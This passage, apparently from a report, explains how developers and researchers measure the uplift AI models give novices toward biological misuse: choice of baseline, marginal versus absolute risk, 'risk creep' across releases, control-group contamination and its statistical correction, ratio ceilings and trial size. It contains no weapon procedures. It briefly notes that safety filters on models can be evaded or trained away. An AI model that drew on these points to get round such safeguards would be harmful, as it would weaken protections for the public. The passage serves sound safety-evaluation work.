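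The 2-point figure holds only if novices can get to 20% without the new model, which depends on whether other chatbots would help them. If those chatbots refused most dangerous requests and their filters were hard to evade, the figure for a malicious novice without the new model would be closer to 8%. An evaluator who tested rival models with their safeguards switched off would then understate what an unprotected new model adds. Assuming that the filters work would also be a mistake. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) warns against treating closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, as intrinsically safer, and recommends examining how good the existing protections are.

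Some of the 20% is also more durable than the rest. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters, which would lower the baseline. But once a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded. If a company argues that its chatbot adds little because a rival's closed chatbot offers the same help, it is assuming that the rival will keep offering that help.

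Attackers also have to know which chatbot to use. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that attackers might pick a well-known model over a more capable one, and that switching between models is not always easy. Suppose a novice would otherwise have used no chatbot but tries the new one because its maker is famous. The new model raises her chance of success by 13 percentage points, from 8% to 21%. The 2-point figure applies to a novice who already uses the best available chatbot.

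An irresponsible developer can also shift the baseline. If one company releases a powerful model with no safeguards, every later model adds less uplift by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point, which applies even if every other company measures its uplift honestly.

### How small steps add up

Each new model becomes part of the present-day baseline for the next one, so a long series of small increases can pass without any release looking dangerous. Suppose novices start with a success rate of 5%, nothing changes except AI, and each release raises the rate by a fifth of its current value. A company that acts only if a model at least doubles the present-day rate would not act on any of these releases.

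| Release | Novices who succeed | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | 1 |
| First | 6% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 7.2% | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Third | 8.6% | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| Fourth | 10.4% | 1.2 | 2.07 |

If the company compares each model with the one before it, the ratio is always 1.2 and never reaches the trigger. If it compares each model with the original baseline, the fourth release reaches the trigger, because 1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep".

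Eventually, no model could set off the trigger. At this pace, the thirteenth release would raise the success rate above 50%, and no later model could double its predecessor's rate even if every novice who used it succeeded.

A developer could also avoid the trigger by releasing smaller improvements more often. If each release raised the rate by 10% instead of 20%, doubling the original figure would take eight releases, and at 5% it would take fifteen. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* raises this objection and suggests that limiting how fast risk may rise would make more sense than limiting each step, though its author had not seen anyone propose this. The post also considers ten companies that each add 1% in a month. If they did so every month and the increases compounded, the total would double in about seven months.

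A fixed baseline captures uplift that builds up across releases, but every model after the fourth is above the threshold, whether it adds a great deal or nothing. A company that wants to tell later models apart needs either further thresholds above the first or a second comparison with what was already available.

In version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic used a moving reference point to decide when to test a model fully and a fixed one to interpret the results. It ran a quick check on each new model and carried out full tests only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had them. This meant at least four times the *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with more efficient training methods, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and related techniques. Because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had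 fully tested, rather than the last one it had released, a series of small improvements would eventually lead to full tests. If each model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth would have about five times as much as the last fully tested model and would therefore need full tests. For weapons, Anthropic then judged the model against what people could do in 2023.

### The argument for marginal risk

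*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Much of the debate about it began with open-weight models, because a developer can't monitor or recall a model that people run on their own computers. By early 2024, researchers had warned that such models could help with biological weapons, scams and disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues replied that many of these warnings didn't compare the models with what people could already do without them. For example, researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but people could already find that information online.

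Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step analysis to make disagreements about misuse easier to resolve. A researcher first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The next two steps are to describe how serious the threat already is without open models and how society defends against it. The researcher looks for evidence that open models increase the threat only after completing these steps. The last two steps are to consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk and to state the assumptions behind the analysis.

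They take account of defences, which an uplift trial does not measure. Suppose a new model raises novices' success from 20% to 22% in two countries, but only one has strict checks on orders of dangerous materials and can produce vaccines quickly. Uplift is the same in both, but the model adds less risk in the country with better defences. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise notes that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as uplift grows.

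Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including the one on biosecurity. They claimed that none of the six, on its own, showed that open models had increased the risk to society, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

They also did not use the concept to excuse every model, and their opposite conclusions about two harms show that the method is at least sensitive to evidence. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to create and people could easily get around any restrictions built into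 the models.

*Absolute risk*, the total chance and scale of harm, is also hard to estimate because it requires evidence about catastrophes, which are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Williams and colleagues therefore consider marginal risk generally easier to measure and often the sensible choice, although they object to one use of it. An evaluator can find that a model raises success on a laboratory task from 20% to 22% without knowing how many people would attempt an attack.

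According to *International AI Safety Report*, there was broad agreement by January 2025 that the risks of making AI more open should be judged by how much risk openness adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise holds that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces cheap, accessible capabilities. It also contends that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary systems.

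### Marginal to what?

Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with several baselines, including closed models and older technology such as web search, and they also allow "possibly hypothetical" baselines. This flexibility suits a research framework, but a claim of "low marginal risk" is almost impossible to interpret without a stated baseline. If the new model in the example were open-weight, its estimated marginal uplift would be 14 points compared with web search and other non-AI resources, but 2 points compared with the chatbots already on sale.

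Developers use different baselines. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models among them. They warn that this inconsistency can hide a rise in absolute risk across the industry and create a false sense of safety. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reaches a similar conclusion about safety policies and recommends that developers state which baseline they use.

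Other critics object to the idea of marginal risk itself, not only to unclear labels. *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers with two laboratories that do dangerous research on viruses, each careless enough to have a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. The first laboratory's carelessness would not excuse the second's. In the post's view, talk of marginal risk makes the same excuse sound reasonable for AI developers.

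The analogy works well for accidents, because separate accident risks roughly add up. With two such laboratories whose accidents are independent, the monthly chance of a pandemic is 1.99%, so the second adds nearly a full percentage point. Risks from misuse don't add up in the same way, because an attacker who already has one capable chatbot gains little from another that gives the same answers. In the invented example, rivals can already do most of what the new model can do.

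A commenter on the post made a similar point about a different danger, an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. In the commenter's deliberately simple model, each developer has an 80% chance of building such a system, and there is a 90% chance that the first one built is unsafe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The post's author accepted that the original arithmetic, which divided the total risk roughly equally among developers, was too naive, but said it is more accurate when the risks are smaller.

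But overlap between models can leave nobody responsible for their total uplift. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either model alone would raise novices' success from 8% to 20%. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds nothing because the other's is available, even though together they have added 12 percentage points. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

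The right baseline therefore depends partly on who is making the decision. If one of the two companies believes that the other will go ahead regardless, the present-day baseline correctly shows that withholding its model would achieve nothing. A government that could restrict both models, or two companies willing to agree on a common rule, would be deciding about all 12 points and should compare the present with a world in which neither model is available. This is the blog post's strongest argument. The blog post objects less to individual companies reasoning on the margin than to making that reasoning a norm, because such a norm discourages the cooperation that could lower the total.

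### Limits that don't move

Older industries offer a way to limit total risk, using thresholds that do not loosen when another airline or power station becomes more dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues describe how American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable.

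European transport regulation has a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This is stricter than accepting a small marginal risk, which allows a small increase with each release. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new chatbot adds to those people can already use, and the risk from an open-weight model remains after its successor comes out.

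An absolute limit for biological misuse would be much harder to set because no one has a record of past accidents like the one an aviation regulator can draw on. That lack of data also makes marginal risk attractive. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests combining the two approaches. Companies or regulators would first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk, then assess how much closer each model brings them to it. Agreeing on that level is the difficult part. Once it was set, a company could accept the 2-point increase in the example if novices were still well below the level, and refuse the same increase if it would take them over.

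A ceiling would also have to apply after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cautions that a comparison made on release day can't show how much harm an open-weight model will eventually cause, because people can train it further and weaken its protections. It proposes deciding in advance what will trigger new evaluations. A model that added 2 points at launch might add more a year later, even if the other models in the baseline had stayed the same.

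### Matching the baseline to the question

To measure how much generative AI has increased the danger, evaluators need a no-generative-AI baseline, which gives 14 points in the example. To measure how much easier the task has become since 2021 for any reason, they need the fixed-date baseline, which gives 17. A company that wants to know what its next release will change, assuming everyone else carries on as before, needs the present-day baseline, which gives 2. It is a mistake to use one of these figures to answer another question. For example, a company that cites the 2 points as proof that AI has barely affected biological risk leaves out the 12 points from earlier generative AI.

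Publishing all four success rates would let readers make any of these comparisons. A company could measure three of the rates by recruiting three groups of novices today: one with no chatbots, one with the chatbots already on sale, and one with those chatbots and the new model. It would have to estimate the fourth, the 5% rate for 2021, because a trial run today can't measure how novices would have done then.

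## Setting up a comparison group without AI

Once evaluators have chosen a baseline, they have to turn it into rules for a control group, such as which websites participants may open, whom they may ask for help and how long they may take. Then they have to enforce those rules on people who may use chatbots every day. Both the rules and their enforcement affect the control group's success rate, and therefore the measured uplift.

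### AI in the toolset of 2021

OpenAI's 2021 baseline, read literally, lets the control group use some AI. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, so developers in many countries could sign up and use a web page that continued whatever text they typed. GPT-3 was much less useful to a beginner than ChatGPT, because OpenAI had not trained it to hold a conversation. A question about a failed experiment could produce an answer, an invented fact or a list of further questions.

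Which AI tools a control group may use depends on the baseline. By mid-2021, search engines and translation websites had used neural networks for several years. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, began a limited preview of its coding assistant Copilot in June 2021. In July, DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, along with a free database of the protein shapes it had predicted.

| Resource | Status in 2021 | Tools of 2021, read literally | Today's tools without generative AI |
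|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | On sale to developers | Included | Excluded |
| Copilot | Limited preview | Doubtful, since few people had access | Excluded |
| AlphaFold 2 | Free code and database | Included | Probably included, since it predicts shapes and doesn't write text |
| Machine translation | In everyday use | Included | Unclear, since it generates text |
| AI-written answers above search results | Not yet launched | Excluded | Excluded |
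| Biological design models released since 2021 | Not yet available | Excluded | Unclear, since some generate new sequences |

These choices matter little for a novice in a laboratory, who would rarely have been able to save a cell culture with GPT-3's help and would have had no use for a predicted protein structure. They matter more for work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices with and without chatbots on eight sets of biology problems, and recruited 47 people who already knew some Python for the coding tasks. The controls had no AI assistance, and might have written code faster with the 2021 version of Copilot. If the baseline is read literally as "tools available in 2021", they therefore had slightly too few tools.

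### What "unlimited access" might include

The control group in the eight-week laboratory trial had less than the "unlimited" access in OpenAI's threshold. Hong and colleagues report that controls could use search engines, YouTube, online courses, free textbooks and public databases of scientific papers. They could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email, chatrooms and messaging apps so that nobody outside the trial could help.

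Unlimited access would add journal subscriptions. Paid services are harder to classify. In 2021, anyone who could hire a company to carry out a standard laboratory procedure did not need to learn it, so a control group with a purchasing account might succeed at a task without gaining the skill it was meant to test.

Including a human tutor would change the baseline most. If unlimited access included a microbiologist on call, a chatbot would provide uplift only if it helped more than the microbiologist did, and few models would reach the threshold. OpenAI probably did not intend this, since it lists expert-like help among its examples of dangerous assistance.

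The ban on outside help has a similar effect on a smaller scale. A beginner in 2021 could have posted a photograph of her dying cells on a forum and asked what had gone wrong. A chatbot can now give much the same help, so a trial that bans forum posts removes the chatbot's closest substitute and may overstate uplift compared with 2021. The ban is still reasonable, because an attacker might not want to describe the project to strangers and researchers can't ensure that every participant gets equally helpful replies. But the first reason is an assumption about attackers' behaviour, and it would apply equally to a control group with a 2021 baseline.

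Even a single document can affect the measured uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave participants in one task, a long virology design problem, the published paper on which it was based. This was the only one of their eight problem sets on which the chatbot group did not score significantly higher, averaging 0.53 out of 1 compared with 0.58 for the controls. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem, so the chatbots had less to add. This was only one task, with about 15 participants, and a section was accidentally missing from the instructions. Still, the result suggests that some of the uplift in other tasks came from finding the right source, and that a more generous definition of "access" would have reduced it.

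### Time, money, teams and skill

Deadlines affect the two groups differently. In the laboratory trial, participants with chatbots learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner than the controls. If a model mainly saves time, a short trial will exaggerate its effect on success rates and a long one will let the controls catch up. But extra time doesn't always help the controls catch up. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer every 30 minutes, and on most problem sets the chatbot group's scores kept rising while the controls' barely changed.

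A comparison between groups with different time limits is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with chatbots beat experts without them on three of four problem sets. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on at least three of the four. The novices' advantage may reflect the extra time as well as the chatbots.

Security concerns can also limit how long participants work. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students researched five steps in making a biological threat, half of them with GPT-4. OpenAI kept the sessions to five hours for security reasons. Only two participants failed to finish, and the median time was about three hours. But the limit meant OpenAI could only set tasks that fit within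 an afternoon, while an attacker could spend months on the same steps.

Money affects written plans and laboratory work differently. Gupta and colleagues gave the fictional attacker in their biological scenario a total budget of $7,500, which both groups had to plan around. In the laboratory trial, participants chose freely from an inventory that included items they did not need, so a wrong choice wasted time but no money. If they had been given a small budget, a few such mistakes could have ended the project. Good advice on what to order would then have helped more, and bad advice would have done more harm. The chatbots in that trial often recommended the wrong materials.

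OpenAI tested individuals, though it acknowledges that groups carried out some past bioterror attacks. Members of a group can divide the reading, check each other's work and recruit someone who already knows the techniques. These advantages raise the success rate without AI, so a chatbot that acts as a knowledgeable colleague might add less. OpenAI says its conclusions may have differed from those of an earlier study by RAND, a research institute, partly because RAND's participants worked in teams.

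Prior skill is the hardest of these factors to control, because volunteers are not typical beginners. OpenAI's students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than it had expected. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. But when 127 participants took a reasoning test at the end of the trial, both groups averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. Among the controls, each additional standard deviation in score was associated with nearly double the odds of successfully growing cells. A control group of average reasoning ability would probably have done worse.

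### Biological tools that are AI but not chatbots

Participants who are barred from using chatbots can still use other kinds of AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers AI systems built for biology, often called *biological design tools*, such as models trained on genetic data that predict the effect of a mutation or help design new biological parts. Hong and colleagues blocked "all known LLM-based tools" but not public databases, so their rules would not have stopped a control participant from looking up a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold.

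This has mattered little for novices because the tools are hard to use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users often have to know which tool suits the problem, type commands, prepare data in the right format and write their own scripts to connect the tools. A novice in a control group could therefore have free, legal access to a dozen such tools without benefiting from any of them.

*Agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, can take over much of this. The Forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which agents handled basic tasks in choosing and running biological tools. Even an agent that knows no more biology than a textbook can therefore give a novice abilities that neither would have alone.

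Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of novices succeed at a computer-based proxy task with neither an agent nor design tools, 6% with the tools alone, 12% with the agent alone and 30% with both. If both groups may use the tools, the agent's uplift is 24 points. If neither group may use them, it is 7 points. If only the agent group may use them, the measured uplift is 25 points, one of which the tools would have provided without the agent. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing AI systems and biological tools in combination, since separate tests would miss most of this effect. The control group should therefore get the same tools without the agent, even if its members rarely use them.

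Setting up a comparison group is straightforward only if the baseline allows today's tools. With a 2021 baseline, the controls could use AlphaFold 2 but none of its successors, while an agent in the model group could run the latest versions. The result would combine the agent's contribution with five years of progress in biological software.

### Keeping chatbots away from the control group

Researchers can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2021. Search engines now show AI-written answers, people use chatbots to write web pages, and many volunteers have already learned some of their science from a chatbot. *Contamination* occurs when members of the control group use AI even though they are meant to work without it, and each way of preventing this makes the trial less realistic.

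Filtering search results is the easiest method. Zhang and colleagues told their controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which lists links without an AI summary. This hardly changes how people search, but it depends on each participant remembering to click the tab. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries and chatbot websites on participants' devices and on the laboratory's network. They also had to consider AI features inside ordinary websites. For example, they blocked Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers, even for the model group, so that everyone in that group used chatbots from the same three companies.

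Neither kind of filter removes ordinary-looking pages written with a chatbot. Researchers could avoid most of these pages by giving controls only copies archived before a chosen date. This would come closest to a true 2021 baseline, but archives have gaps, particularly for video, and researchers can't restore a search engine's 2021 rankings. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so an archive without most of its videos would have weakened the controls considerably. OpenAI, Hong and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all gave their controls the live web.

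Monitoring can catch people who try to get around the filters. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops and phones, recorded which programs and websites participants used, and kept the two groups in separate rooms. Each participant had at most 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. Homework was also banned, so a participant whose experiment failed was not allowed to read about it that evening, as a real beginner could. The ban applied to both groups, so the comparison is still fair, but both groups are less like people working at home.

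OpenAI was stricter with its experts, some of whom used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. It confiscated their phones at a secure site, and a proctor watched their screens. Researchers can supervise people this closely for an afternoon, but doing so for eight weeks would be expensive, and few volunteers would agree to it.

Some researchers also rely on participants having little to gain from cheating. Zhang and colleagues recorded every chatbot query on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that cheating was unlikely in the written tasks because most participants were staff who worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. This is reasonable, but it does not cover the people who did the coding tasks. Participants with no reason to cheat may also have little reason to persist, unlike an attacker, who is presumably determined.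 In the same trial, a few participants found some of the test questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one problem set early and asked participants not to look at the answers to another.

### What to do with people who broke the rules

OpenAI warned its control group that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. The threat may deter cheating, but disqualifying those who cheat can bias the result. Suppose a quarter of the control group are struggling and would succeed only 4% of the time without AI, while the rest would succeed 12% of the time, so the whole group's true rate is 10%. If all the strugglers use a chatbot and the researchers remove them, the remaining controls succeed 12% of the time. The model group still includes its own strugglers, so the two groups are no longer comparable. If the model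 group's rate is 30%, the measured uplift ratio falls from 3 to 2.5.

Medical researchers usually avoid this problem by counting participants in the group they were first assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Hong and colleagues did the same in their main analysis. They then asked controls in an exit survey how often they had used AI during the trial. Of the 76 controls, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in no more than a quarter of sessions), and seven did not answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

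People may not admit to breaking a rule, so the four who reported using AI are probably a minimum. If all seven who gave no answer had also used it, the total would be 11 of 76, or about 14%. Even that would be fairly low contamination for people who could use their own phones every evening for eight weeks.

No filter or survey can remove what participants already know. About half the students in OpenAI's trial, which took place before February 2024, used language models daily outside it. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training in chatbot use before dividing them into groups. This put everyone on a similar footing, but it meant that the control group had also been exposed to chatbots.

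Prior chatbot use could bias the baseline in either direction. A student who learned biology with a chatbot's help may know more than a similar student did in 2021, which would lower the measured uplift. She may also be worse at finding and judging sources, which would raise it. OpenAI found no effect of previous use on accuracy, but its groups were too small to rule one out.

Participants can even carry what they learn from AI into the control condition. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten participants alternated between working with and without chatbots for two months. Differences in ability mattered less because each person was compared with herself, but anything she learned from a chatbot in one task could help her in the next. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by having participants who tried both conditions work without the model first.

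### Volunteers who won't give up AI

The people who agree to work without AI may also differ from those who refuse. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it tried to repeat a study of experienced programmers. In the first study, using data from February to June 2025, AI tools made programmers take 19% longer to complete tasks. METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. The programmers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

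By early 2026, METR considered the new data unreliable for measuring how much AI was helping. More programmers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided proposing tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when told not to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

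The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. In the raw data, tasks took 18% less time with AI among returning programmers and 4% less among new ones, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so enthusiasm for AI may not explain all of the recruitment trouble.

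Biology trials avoid part of this problem because researchers set the tasks, so participants can't hold back the ones they would rather do with a chatbot. These trials can still lose people at recruitment. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment, which would include people willing to take part only with AI, but they still recruited 153 of their target of 160 in the summer of 2025. The control group also didn't have more dropouts than the AI group, with 64 people in each attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Novices have no laboratory routine built around AI, which may make working without it easier for them to accept than it was for METR's programmers.

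Recruitment may become harder as more people get used to learning with chatbots. METR is considering shorter, more intensive studies, perhaps with higher pay. It could also assign each programmer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Programmers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Most biology trials already assign people this way. Higher pay would help them recruit, though it might also attract people with more skill or persistence than the novices developers worry about.

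### Correcting a diluted result

If some people in the control group use AI, the trial understates uplift. Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 30% succeed with it, a true gain of 20 points and a ratio of 3. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, its success rate becomes 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%. The measured gain then falls to 15 points and the ratio to 2.

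The measured uplift can also shrink because some people in the model group may not use the chatbot. In OpenAI's trial, a small but significant fraction of those with GPT-4 never sent it a message. If only 80% of the model group use AI, the group's success rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%, rather than 30%.

| What happens | Control group succeeds | Model group succeeds | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
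| Everyone follows their assignment | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| A quarter of controls use AI | 15% | 30% | 15 points | 2 |
| A quarter of controls use AI, and a fifth of the model group do not | 15% | 26% | 11 points | 1.7 |

Researchers can undo the dilution by dividing the measured gain by the difference in AI use between the groups. Here 80% of one group and 25% of the other used AI, a difference of 0.55. Dividing the measured gain of 11 points by 0.55 gives the original 20.

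This works because random assignment puts the same mix of people in both groups. Suppose 25 in every 100 people will use AI whatever the researchers tell them, 20 will never use it, and 55 will follow instructions. The first two kinds of people behave the same way in both groups, so they cancel out when researchers subtract one success rate from the other. The whole gain of 11 successes per hundred therefore comes from the 55 who follow instructions, which is a gain of 20 percentage points among them.

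The correction therefore estimates uplift only for people who follow the rules. It will miss any extra gain from AI among determined rule-breakers, whom an attacker may well resemble. It also recovers the 20-point gain but not the ratio of 3. To work out the ratio, researchers need the success rate without AI, which they can calculate as 15% − 0.25 × 20 = 10% if they also assume that AI helps everyone equally and that the people who use it are otherwise as capable as those who don't.

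Group assignment must also affect success only by changing whether a person uses AI. This assumption would fail if controls gave up because they felt deprived. In the laboratory trial, controls became more convinced over time that chatbots would have helped them, but the two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so there is little sign that this happened. There must also be no people who use AI only because they were told not to.

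The calculation assumes that any AI the control group secretly uses is as helpful as the model under test. Suppose the control group could get only a weaker chatbot, which raises success to 20% instead of 30%. The group's success rate would be 12.5%, and dividing the 13.5-point difference between the groups by 0.55 would give an estimated uplift of 24.5 points, which is too high. The calculation also treats AI use as all or nothing, although participants in the laboratory trial ranged from almost no use to very heavy use.

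Finally, this calculation depends on an accurate count of who used AI as much as on the success rates, so participants need to answer the exit survey honestly. If a quarter of the controls used AI but only 5% admitted it, the difference in use would appear to be 0.75, and the corrected gain would be 14.7 points instead of 20.

Correcting for contamination means dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in their AI use, which can enlarge the difference in outcomes but can't reverse it. Contamination therefore can't explain the main result of the laboratory trial, in which a slightly smaller share of the chatbot group than of the control group finished the core tasks.

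Heavy contamination makes the correction almost useless. If 70% of controls and 80% of the model group used AI, their success rates would be 24% and 26%. Dividing the 2-point gain by 0.1, the difference in AI use, still gives 20 points, but it also multiplies any error by ten, so a chance error of one point in the measured gain would shift the estimate by ten points.

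## Measuring the difference: tasks, ratios and sample size

Even with a clean control group, researchers have to choose what to score and how to express the difference between the groups. The control group's success rate affects both choices because it limits how large a ratio can be and determines how many people a trial needs.

### What researchers can score

Written plans cover the most steps, because participants can describe steps they could not be allowed to carry out. In one of its trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists from Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. Gupta and colleagues had experts rate each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the ratings are forecasts. Anthropic notes that written plans leave out tacit knowledge,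 access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

Questions with an answer key depend less on a grader's opinion. But whoever wrote the question has already identified and clearly described the problem, which a beginner with a failed experiment may be unable to do. Questions also stop being informative as models improve. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, AI systems have rapidly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

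Computer tasks, such as writing code to process genetic data, test whether a person can produce something that works. They leave out all the physical work.

Laboratory tasks with harmless materials include that work. In the eight-week trial, Hong and colleagues used instruments to count living cells and sent DNA samples away for sequencing, so participants could not pass just by describing the work well. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the workflow into separate tasks, which participants did not have to combine. Participants also did not have to hide what they were doing. The researchers caution that success in the trial doesn't mean a person could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project.

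### Points, ratios, time and pass marks

Suppose 20 of 100 controls complete a task, compared with 35 of 100 people who have the model. The difference is 15 percentage points and the uplift ratio is 1.75.

The difference is closer to what matters for harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. But a 15-point gain on a proxy task can't be carried over to a real task at which almost everyone fails. A ratio is easier to carry over, because an evaluator can multiply an unaided attacker's chance of success by 1.75 even if that chance is one in a million. This assumes the model helps in the same proportion on both tasks, which a trial of the proxy alone can't confirm.

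A third measure, the *odds ratio*, is easy to mistake for the uplift ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with chatbots were "4.16× more accurate" than controls, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The odds ratio is close to the uplift ratio when success is rare, but the gap widens as success becomes more common.

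Time saved matters if an attacker has a deadline or might be caught, but people who never finish have no finishing time. If researchers compare only those who finish, a model that helps weaker participants finish on the last day will seem to slow people down. Hong and colleagues avoided this by using an average that, in effect, counts non-finishers as taking until the end of the trial.

Researchers can also count how many people reach a threshold score. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI chose 8 out of 10 for accuracy as the level that would raise concern, although in principle only a 10 meant that the step would work. A threshold keeps small improvements to very poor answers from counting as dangerous, but it also misses progress that doesn't cross it. If a model raised everyone's score from 6 to 7, the share reaching 8 would not change. In the laboratory trial, the chatbot group was ahead at 21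 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, even though it had no lead in completing the core sequence.

### The ceiling on ratios

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the control group's rate. The same gain of 15 percentage points produces a much larger ratio when the control group's rate is low than when it is high.

| Controls succeed | Model group succeeds | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
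|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 16 | 100 |
| 5% | 20% | 4 | 20 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 4 |
| 60% | 75% | 1.25 | 1.67 |

Because of this ceiling, the trial of written plans could not have reached the higher of Anthropic's two published thresholds. In the system card, or safety report, released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic stated that uplift of at least 5 times would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. The controls in the trial averaged 25% of the available marks, so the ratio could not have exceeded 4 even if everyone with Claude had written a flawless plan. A ratio of 5 would have been possible only if the controls had averaged 20% or less.

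Anthropic gives an alternative trigger, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", without defining it. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to meet, because the controls were only 75 points below the maximum score. If it means that the model group's score reaches 80%, a ratio of 3.2 would have been enough.

The controls averaged 25%, so people using a model would reach the lower limit of 2.8 if they averaged 70%. People with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as a ratio of 2.53 and judged too close to the limit to rule out dangerous uplift. But the score needed to reach the limit depends on the controls. If they had averaged 36%, perhaps because they had more time or better sources, reaching 2.8 would have required a score above 100%, so every possible result would have counted as acceptable.

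The mismatch probably arose because Anthropic took the figures from an analysis of real-world risk and applied a similar threshold to the written trial. It considered this cautious, since written plans are a weaker test than real attempts. A fivefold increase is possible in the real world, where few unaided attackers would succeed, but not on a marking scale where the controls already have a quarter of the marks, which limits any increase to fourfold.

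A modest ratio in average marks can also correspond to a large ratio in completed plans. Suppose a plan has five steps, all of which must work. Controls get each step right 50% of the time, and people with a model get each right 80% of the time. Average marks rise from 50% to 80%, a ratio of 1.6. If the steps are independent, the share of plans with all five steps right rises from 3% (0.5⁵) to 33% (0.8⁵), a ratio of more than 10. In Anthropic's trial, nobody in any group avoided critical failures, so counting only plans without them would have left no successes to compare.

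Ratios are unstable when the controls rarely succeed. If one of 100 controls and four of 100 people with the model complete a task, the ratio is 4. One more success among the controls would cut it to 2, and one fewer would make it undefined. Either change would move the difference in success rates, which is 3 percentage points, by only one point.

### How many people a trial needs

Two groups will differ a little by chance even if the model has no effect. By convention, researchers call a difference *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial's *statistical power* is its probability of giving a significant result when the model has an effect of a stated size. Researchers often aim for 80% power.

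Suppose 5% of novices would succeed without a model and 10% with it. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

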